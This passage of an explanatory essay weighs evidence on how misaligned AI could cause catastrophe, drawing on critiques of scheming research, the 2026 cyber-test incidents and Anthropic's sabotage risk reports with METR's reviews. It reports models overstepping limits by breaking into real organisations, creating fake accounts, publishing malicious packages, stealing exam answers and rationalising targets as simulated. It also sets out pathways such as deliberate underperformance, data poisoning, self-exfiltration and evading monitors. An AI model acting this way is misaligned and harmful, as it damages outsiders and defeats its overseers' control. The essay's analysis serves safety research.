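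This could distort a ranking as well as the individual rates. Anthropic found that unspoken awareness was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes independence and the discovery of wrongdoing. A model might recognise a dramatic blackmail scenario as a test but not a dull one about leaving a bad result out of a report. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, blackmail will then rank too low relative to the omission. The distortion is only a possibility, because Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's behaviour on the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion.

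### Disputes over the quality of the evidence

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Admirers of a chimpanzee called Washoe emphasised that she had signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. But researchers had not counted how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the signs.

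Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in language that assumes they have intentions. They suggest a harmless equivalent of the shutdown test. If a model were told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better, it might waver between the two. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, but it has the same structure as a model's choice between finishing its problems and shutting down.

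AISI's own tests later produced an example of unintended prompting. The AI model that played the user had instructions to look for misalignment. In some runs it turned a harmless task about improving a model's maths into one about doing pupils' homework for them, and the model under test sometimes refused that task. Souly and colleagues removed those instructions from some scenarios to measure their effect.

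Summerfield and colleagues also answer several likely objections. One is that a single example is enough when the worst case is catastrophic, because it proves that the behaviour is possible. They respond that without repetition nobody can tell a tendency from a fluke. Another is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whatever its propensities. They accept that capability creates some risk but consider it a different order of risk, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI models are improving quickly.

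Some later experiments address part of the criticism. *Instrumental Choices*, for example, uses eight versions of each task, which is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues want. Their objection about role-play is harder to answer. A blackmail message could do real damage even if the model that sent it was only following a story, so the risk still matters. But if the model was role-playing, the result is a poor basis for ranking pathways, because the researcher who wrote the story chose the pathway.

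In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence more systematically, using 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently scored each study for construct validity (whether it measures the property it claims to), content validity (whether it covers the whole property) and external validity (whether the result holds outside the test). The team also checked how much stricter or more lenient scoring would change the verdicts.

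| Property | Verdict | Range under stricter and more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a wrong goal that happened to fit the training | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
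| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about its own circumstances | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

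They describe loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely. No study had high external validity. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, but the verdicts were still weak.

The verdicts also rest on models released up to mid-2025, so some may be out of date. The verdict on situational awareness looks the most doubtful, since UK AISI found that all four models in its 2026 tests could reliably tell test scenarios from real use when asked. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, though the part that most affects these experiments.

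A planner can't use the verdicts to rank pathways. Strategic deception has the broadest evidence, but it would help a system on almost any pathway, from sabotaged research to an engineered pandemic. Autonomous replication ranks lower because the two studies of it conflict, though no one has shown that models can't do it.

Uuk and colleagues suspect that for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity. A fully realistic test of whether a model would escape its developer's control would have to give it a real chance to escape. Researchers will therefore tend to have better evidence about pathways they can safely rehearse than about those they can't, regardless of which are more dangerous. Uuk and colleagues also recommend monitoring AI systems in real use and reporting incidents, but they warn that people might not detect the most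 severe incidents or be able to recover from them.

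## What misbehaving systems have done in recorded incidents

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that AI models had attacked real people or organisations during tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* also cites incidents at Meta and Google. These cases matter for ranking pathways because nobody had scripted the attacks on outsiders, so the models found those routes themselves.

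In the best-documented cases, the model was playing capture the flag, an exercise where the player breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Testers use it to measure hacking ability, so they usually switch off the filters that stop a released model from carrying out cyberattacks.

### Fake accounts in the UK test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of such a test with seven models in July 2026. The institute gave the models open internet access to download tools. In 10 of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs.

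In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to reach the flag through a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted a change containing malicious code, then created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also posted public messages offering to work with other AI agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

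AISI concludes that the model did all this to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because the model did the same in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed. Nobody had told it whether it could deceive people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

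AISI's researchers later replayed the episode from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They inserted up to 16 notes into the model's summary of its own work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four notes, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every run with all 16 notes. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

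The *Alignment Investigation* calls this "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments all favoured carrying on. It often took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI agent. Sometimes it argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because every permitted way in looked blocked, and used this to justify a forbidden one.

### The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face

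OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then got into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the aim was to get the solutions to the test.

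These models started with less access than Mythos 5 had in the UK test, and did more to extend it. But if Willison's description is right, the goal of their attack on another company was only to cheat in an exam.

Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack to see whether its own models would do the same. The models could not complete the task honestly, and the researchers made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of eight Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports the earlier suggestion that a system's training history predicts its route better than a count of possible goals does, though the evidence comes from one specially trained model in one simulation.

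### Four intrusions in Anthropic's records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found three intrusions into real organisations. It found a fourth in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag tests built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

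| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag from the practice target | Took user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and in one run deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It saw a way to the target through a public software registry | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
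| An internal research model | The practice target shut down automatically | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into an outsider's machine and collected more passwords | It used up its budget |

Two of these cases resemble the single-exit tests, in which a model has only one route to its goal. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and told the model it could quit without penalty if the environment had failed, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. A working way to give up might have prevented the original attack, so the attack doesn't show that the model preferred breaking into a company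 to stopping.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents changed between July and September. It first described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, reasoning that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. By then, Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident involving that model on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

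Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays, it continued 69% of the time, and still did so 67% of the time when given further proof that the company was real. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate

The first three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5's rate in the UK test was nine in 43, or about one in five, which is nearly 5,000 times as high.

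The two figures measure different things. Anthropic estimates that Claude could have obtained internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs. These include runs in which it never reached the internet, and presumably many in which it could get the flag as intended and had no reason to look elsewhere. In the UK test, the internet was open in every run. To estimate how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance, a planner would need to know how many runs had both open internet access and a stalled task. Anthropic doesn't give that number in either account.

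The numerator was also incomplete, because Anthropic says its first search missed a set of runs with internet access that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million would be an even less meaningful rate, because most of those transcripts were unrelated to the situations that produced the incidents.

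### Means to finish a task

In all of these accounts, a model used whatever access it had to get around an obstacle to its task, and none of them describes a plan to gain power. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. The UK case did involve concealment and an attempt to recruit other agents, but both were means of completing the challenge.

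Mythos 5 looked for resources while trying to publish its package. It needed an account, which required an email address, and it treated a phone number as necessary to get one. It searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, with money as a means to an unrelated end. The model then found a free email service and went on with the package. This looks more like seeking money for a specific task than accumulating wealth, but the model never obtained any money, so the episode can't show what it would have done with any surplus.

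Least-effort reasoning explains part of this behaviour. In Anthropic's incidents, the models mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and moved on when a route failed. In one replay, researchers told Mythos 5 plainly that the software registry was on the live internet. It never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it. This fits well with Yudkowsky's prediction that a system will take the open route nearest to a blocked one.

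A developer would be wrong to assume that every misbehaving system adapts to a defence. When Anthropic replayed the incidents with a filter that blocks dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the blocked action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, and the research model rarely continued after a block.

The theory also has trouble explaining the amount of effort. Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to publish a malicious package and doing so, when it could have reported failure instead. The fuller formula handles this better. If effort is almost no burden to a model and it loses nothing by failing, then any route with some chance of success is worth more than giving up. The model should also prefer the route most likely to work, however much effort it takes.

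Even the fuller formula can't explain the effect of reminders. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. What the model stood to gain or lose was the same either way, so a system weighing the two would have had no reason to act differently. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues with something because it has already been doing it.

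### From a stolen flag to a catastrophe

When a system takes an easy route to a small goal, that is weak evidence about how it would pursue a large one. These models needed only one piece of data and would have been finished once they had it. A catastrophe would normally take many more steps, with people trying to stop the system along the way. The registry removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour. That left enough time to steal a password, but such a quick removal would be a serious setback for a longer campaign.

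The models also had little to lose if they were caught. They were pursuing goals that people had given them, though they used methods that people would have rejected. A system that wanted to gain power over several years would risk its whole plan with every crude break-in, so it might avoid the easily detected methods that these models used. Planners therefore can't use the incidents to estimate how often a system with long-term goals of its own would choose a cyberattack.

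Cyberattacks dominate the record partly because testers asked models to carry them out. Models assigned to attack practice networks will mostly misbehave by attacking other targets. If developers had run 141,006 tests of negotiation instead, the record might be full of threats and lies. In the UK test, a model given a hacking task also used fake accounts to apply social pressure.

Anthropic gave models simulated programming jobs that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted this in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, while the later Mythos 5.1 never did. So some models will try to cross a boundary even when the task doesn't call for an attack, but these were still computing jobs in which the boundary could be crossed by technical means.

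The incidents show that some models will take passwords, invent identities and use outside systems without permission, even for a trivial goal. Many longer pathways to catastrophe would need the same early steps, which strengthens the case for guarding against them. But the incidents don't show which of those pathways a system would follow.

### What gets into the record

Most of these attacks happened without the protections on released models. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. A separate filter for autonomous work would have blocked two of them. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what models attempt than of what would succeed in ordinary use.

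The incidents also came to light rather haphazardly. AISI noticed its incident because general security monitoring, not monitoring for misbehaviour, picked up unusual data leaving a test system. It has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic found incidents from as early as January only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

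Uneven detection can reverse a ranking of incidents by frequency. Suppose that models carry out 10 noisy intrusions and 40 quiet acts of research sabotage, and that people detect 80% of the intrusions but only 5% of the sabotage. The record will show eight intrusions and two acts of sabotage, so intrusion will look four times as common as sabotage when it is a quarter as common. Records of computer break-ins by people have the same weakness.

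Searching complete transcripts avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a victim noticing. But Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that sabotaged an experiment without going online. The search therefore provides good evidence that there were few other intrusions like these, but almost none about whether models sabotaged research.

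A more careful system would leave fewer traces. Anthropic's models did not try to hide what they had done, and Mythos 5 wrote out much of its reasoning. That may mean that current models rarely conceal their actions, or that people have mostly found the incidents in which models didn't conceal them. Even without an attempt to hide, one of Anthropic's existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated.

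Incident databases collect such cases, but they have the same gaps. One entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, draws on Anthropic's own post and news stories about it. A separate entry covers the research model's intrusion and includes press coverage of the same disclosure. A dozen reports in a database may therefore all repeat one organisation's account.

The totals also depend on the unit. AISI's case can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 separate actions, and Anthropic's cases as four incidents or seven runs. Anthropic therefore had four times as many incidents as AISI but fewer runs. A planner comparing pathways should first check that every entry uses the same unit.

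There is much less evidence from ordinary use. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The *Alignment Investigation* cites OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of traffic from internal use showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. That isn't misbehaviour in itself, but Mythos 5 used the same idea to justify its attacks.

Training records show more routine misbehaviour. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was only simulated. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card. Milder rationalising appeared in around 2% of episodes late in training. Most often, the model argued that breaking a rule didn't matter because the tests wouldn't check for it. If deployed models misbehave in similar ways, most cases will be mundane shortcuts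 that people don't think to report as incidents.

### Newer models

AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders as Mythos 5 had. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-bounds target.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
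| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but OpenAI's models got worse with each release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the OpenAI trend in September. A planner can't assume that newer models are either safer or more dangerous.

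The models also gave different reasons when they did not complete an attack. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other five mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5's zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a more capable model with the same tendencies might get past the obstacles.

Anthropic's own simulation gave much higher rates. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, such as faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests, but its successors look much less safe in Anthropic's.

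XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the later Claude models improved. Anthropic has some evidence that better training was the cause. Mythos 5's training had left out several exercises that teach a model to accept failure, and a version trained with a broader set of them rationalised less. AISI thinks the later models may simply be better at recognising when their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs, and its successors raised it much more often.

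GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated. It may have attacked because it treated its environment as fake, so the 32% figure could overstate how often it would attack on the live internet. But Mythos 5 similarly described its surroundings as fake in July, when the maintainer was a real person.

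## How a developer's risk reports weigh pathways

A company that already uses its own AI models has to decide which pathways matter before the evidence from theory, experts, experiments and incidents is consistent. Anthropic has published its reasoning since October 2025 in reports where it lists ways a misaligned model could make a catastrophe more likely and argues that the risk is small.

In the first of these reports, the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

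### Nine pathways and two questions

The pilot's nine pathways are all intermediate, so none would kill anyone directly. For each one, Anthropic asks how often the model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity). It then lists mitigating factors, which are reasons to think the pathway poses little risk, and rates each one weak, moderate or strong. The last column of the table shows the rating for one such factor, the evidence that Opus 4 is not inclined to behave this way.

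| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | High | Low | Strong |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Low | High | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for future misaligned models to use | Low | High | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
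| Leaking the developer's secrets | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Copying itself to an outside computer and operating there | Low | High | Moderate |
| Running without permission on the developer's own computers | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong |

Anthropic uses a pathway's frequency and complexity to work out how much its general evidence about the model counts against that pathway, not to measure how dangerous the pathway is. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it couldn't reliably cover its tracks on complex ones, so it would probably fail on a highly complex pathway. Anthropic also found no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. That counts against high-frequency pathways,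 because the model would have to pursue the same aim in a great many unrelated jobs. Neither kind of evidence counts much against a pathway that needs only one easy act.

A pathway's complexity offers less reassurance as models improve. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The need to misbehave often should offer reassurance for longer, since even a very capable model needs a consistent aim to misbehave consistently.

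### Careless research and leaked secrets

Diffuse underperformance, the first pathway in the table, would involve acts such as writing faulty code, reporting made-up data or pursuing unpromising ideas. Each act is easy, but one spoiled experiment would hardly matter, so the model would have to do this very often without looking much worse at safety research than at other work. Anthropic relies mainly on the lack of any sign that Opus 4 had a goal that would lead it to do this. It counts limited dependence on AI as a moderate factor, because people still took part in every critical stage of the research. It estimated that deliberate underperformance was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard.

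For a leak, by contrast, the model could put information it already had on the open internet, and a handful of leaks could do serious damage. Anthropic had some reason to worry that the model might do this, because in simulated tests Opus 4 would report extreme wrongdoing to outsiders, for example when a company's leaders knowingly let thousands of people be poisoned to protect the share price. Anthropic also ran a small test in which the model, working as a programming assistant, found evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. It leaked nothing in 110 runs, but even if those runs were independent, the true rate of leaking in such situations could be almost 3%.

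Rare misbehaviour matters much more for leaks than for careless work in safety research. Suppose a company gives a model a million jobs and the model acts against it in one of every 10,000, or about 100 times. A hundred leaks could be a disaster for the company, but a hundred pieces of deliberately careless work scattered among a million jobs would probably make little difference to safety research.

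Anthropic concluded that leaks were the least well mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. But it thought a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways. The harm would come from Anthropic losing its competitive advantage, which makes the world more dangerous only if Anthropic's work makes it safer on balance. Anthropic states this assumption openly, and someone who rejects it could reasonably put the catastrophic risk from leaks at zero.

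So leaks rank first by likelihood of an incident, but not necessarily by expected harm. Anthropic says it has no confident ranking by expected harm. Its method is better suited to arguing that every pathway is below some level of concern than to ranking them.

### Why most of the list concerns one company

Seven of the nine pathways involve Anthropic itself. Anthropic expects to give its models many of their most powerful affordances internally first, and large amounts of computing power are easier to access there. A model used inside the company is also more likely to come across plans to replace it, and sabotage there could do more to change the course of AI development.

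These are sensible reasons, but a developer also knows far more about what happens inside its own company than inside its customers'. Anthropic acknowledges being less able to measure and manage risks from customers' use of its models, though it says this was not a major factor in its choice. It thinks major governments account for most of the remaining risk outside AI developers.

The balance may change as more people get access to stronger models. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the general public, it still called the alignment risk very low, but said the release had created "new pathways from which harm could arise".

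### What "sufficiently representative" means

Anthropic calls its nine pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance against catastrophe overall. It doesn't claim that the list is complete, but it expects almost all of the relevant risk to pass through one of the nine, or through something similar that the same mitigating factors would address.

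Those factors therefore matter more than the names on the list. Suppose a planner has left out a pathway in which a model falsifies a company's financial accounts. Evidence that the model has no persistent dangerous goals would count against that pathway, just as it counts against poisoned training data, but a restriction on copying the model's weights would not stop it. A list can represent pathways that nobody wrote down only to the extent that the arguments against the listed pathways also apply to them.

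Anthropic gives no precise probability for any of these risks. It says that the pathways are not well enough understood for it to reach a consensus on a number. That avoids false precision, but it makes the verdicts hard to compare. Nobody outside the company can tell whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and two people inside it could both accept "very low" with different numbers in mind.

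### From nine pathways to eight

By February 2026, the list no longer included leaks, but the other eight pathways remained. The Opus 4.6 report's sections on individual pathways don't explain the change. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic considered leaks too far removed from catastrophe, as it had already said in the pilot.

A threshold that Anthropic set out the same month makes this more plausible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the whole company, prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half or more, for example from 4% to 6%. Leaked strategy documents seem unlikely to raise it that much.

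Dropping leaks for this reason would be defensible, but it removed the only pathway that Anthropic had rated low in both frequency and complexity. Seven of the remaining eight require either a lot of misbehaviour or something fairly difficult, while the requirements for sabotage at other developers vary. Anthropic's general evidence is strongest against those seven. Without an easy, one-off act, the list is a poor test of whether the same evidence would protect against an unlisted one.

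Several mitigating factors also became weaker between the two reports:

| Mitigating factor | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research depends only partly on AI | Moderate | Weak |
| Other AI developers make limited use of Claude | Moderate | Weak |
| Governments give the models restricted access | Strong | Moderate |
| A model that escaped would struggle to fund and run itself | Moderate | Weak |

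Anthropic now thought that deliberate underperformance might quadruple the time needed for an experiment, up from its earlier estimate of triple. Three of the four factors in the table depend on how people use the models, so they could weaken further even if the models never became more inclined to misbehave. The overall rating stayed at "very low but not negligible", but a verbal rating can stay the same while the underlying assessment changes considerably.

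The case for completeness also changed slightly. In the pilot, Anthropic said it could argue that any severe sabotage pathway was largely mitigated. In February, it said the listed pathways, together with others that similar mitigations address, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". The later wording allows for some risk from other pathways, but Anthropic would need to know something about those pathways to be sure they account for only a small part of the total.

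### The August 2026 calculation

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to 15 July. It concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and kept the eight pathways, but it organised the argument around a sum:

**total risk = risk from listed pathways + risk from unlisted pathways + risk from engineered misalignment**

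Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately builds into a model, whereas the other two terms cover misalignment that nobody intended. Anthropic considers the risk low because planting it undetected would be difficult and few people would have a motive. In February, though, it had said that planted behaviour was hard to rule out in models used by governments, where it has less visibility.

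Anthropic then divides the risk from the listed pathways among three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that people have already observed in the models. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is a product:

**risk = probability that it exists × harm it would cause × fraction of the harm left unmitigated**

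| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Known | High probability, low expected harm | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low probability, no separate rating for harm | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when multiplied together | Low |

The least likely kind of misalignment may still carry the most risk. In an invented example, known misalignment is certain to exist and would do 1 unit of harm, of which 10% remains after mitigation, so its risk is 0.1 units. Pervasive misalignment in the same example has only a 0.1% chance of existing but would do 1,000 units of harm, of which 30% remains after mitigation, so its risk is 0.3 units.

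The factors are also linked. Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods used to assess and control them. If so, finding no evidence of dangerous goals is good evidence that the models have none. But if the claim is false, pervasive misalignment becomes both more likely and harder to mitigate. In the example, raising its probability to 1% and the unmitigated fraction to 90% would increase the risk thirtyfold, from 0.3 units to 9. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis is that this claim could be false.

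Readers can't use the sum to rank pathways, because none of its terms belongs to a single pathway. The pathways matter more in Anthropic's argument that it would prevent most of the harm. There, Anthropic distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones, and treats diffuse underperformance and use outside the company separately. It thinks irreversible harm is most likely to come from a model copying itself elsewhere or running without permission on company computers. Planners can use reversibility to help set priorities. If people can undo sabotaged research after discovering it, late discovery may be good enough, but they have to stop an irreversible act beforehand.

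### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

Anthropic made the change because the incidents gave it less reason to trust its general evidence about what models are inclined to do, not because they revealed a new way to corrupt safety research or training data. For instance, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic became less confident in an argument from its experiments with deliberately misaligned models. The misbehaviour in those experiments had been easy to notice, and Anthropic had thought that ordinary training was unlikely to produce misalignment on a similar scale.

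Without numbers, nobody can work out how much the risk rose. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what the models could do. Greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating even if the best estimate hasn't changed much.

### Would the defences work against a ninth pathway?

The seventh claim in Anthropic's August report is "Threat modeling is sufficient", and the argument for it takes up about two of the report's 186 pages. Anthropic says it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could identify. For each pathway, it argues either that the pathway is unlikely or that people would detect or mitigate it before it did catastrophic harm.

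This is a reasonable account of how to make a list, but weak evidence that the list is complete. A team could fail to think of a ninth pathway either because there isn't one or because it is hard to think of. The evidence would be stronger if separate teams had arrived at the same eight without seeing each other's lists. If each new team kept adding pathways, the list would probably still be incomplete.

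A defence built for eight named routes may also do little against a ninth. The best reply is that much of Anthropic's case isn't specific to any route, but that reply depends on the evidence about goals and propensities that the incidents weakened. The reply is also weakest for an easy, one-off act.

### Were the 2026 incidents on the list?

The break-ins and fake accounts of 2026 don't closely fit any of the eight pathways. The nearest is a model copying itself to an outside computer and operating there. The models did act on outsiders' systems, but none of the published accounts describes a model copying its own weights. The pathway involving other AI developers covers models they use in their own research, so an attack on Hugging Face from outside doesn't fit that one either.

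This doesn't prove that the list failed, because the list covers pathways to catastrophe, and stealing the answer to a test doesn't bring a catastrophe much closer. Anthropic could also say that the incidents involved risk factors it had already considered. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems before.

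Still, the incidents suggest a kind of pathway that the list covers poorly. The eight pathways mostly lead to catastrophe by corrupting AI development or government decisions, or by letting a model escape control. In the incidents, models harmed unrelated organisations while trying to finish a task. A more capable model that behaved the same way might disable something important, such as a hospital network, even if it had no goals involving power or its successor. That could be a disaster in itself, and one badly chosen action might be enough to cause it. Anthropic's February threat model allows for innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the pathways mostly involve deliberate sabotage.

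It would be better to ask whether the existing mitigations would have applied to these incidents before adding a ninth pathway for reckless harm to outsiders. If they would have, the list was representative in Anthropic's sense even though it didn't mention this route. If each incident needed a new safeguard, the list was not representative enough.

### What outside reviewers checked

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and that each of the nine pathways contributed little. It also accepted that low risk on all nine would indicate low risk overall. That list still included leaks, so this opinion doesn't automatically extend to the list of eight.

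METR had three significant disagreements with the final version of the pilot, and nine minor ones. Its most important objection was that Anthropic may have been overconfident about how much a model's written reasoning would reveal about its motives. METR also disputed Anthropic's view that a model would gain little by hiding its abilities. Anthropic had argued that a model that looked unreliable would get less access, and so fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a misaligned model might prefer to mislead researchers about the pace of progress while it waited for a better opportunity.

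METR also wanted Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which findings, if wrong, would change the conclusion. That criticism would apply to almost any ranking. Anthropic did include a table of circumstances that would cast doubt on its argument, such as a model passing all of its alignment tests and still carrying out one of the pathways.

METR's access has varied. For the report on Opus 4.6, it saw an unredacted version and other materials, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. For the August misalignment section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight".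 Reviewers who see only the report can test whether its conclusions follow from the evidence, but they can't easily find evidence that the company left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though METR says that it removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

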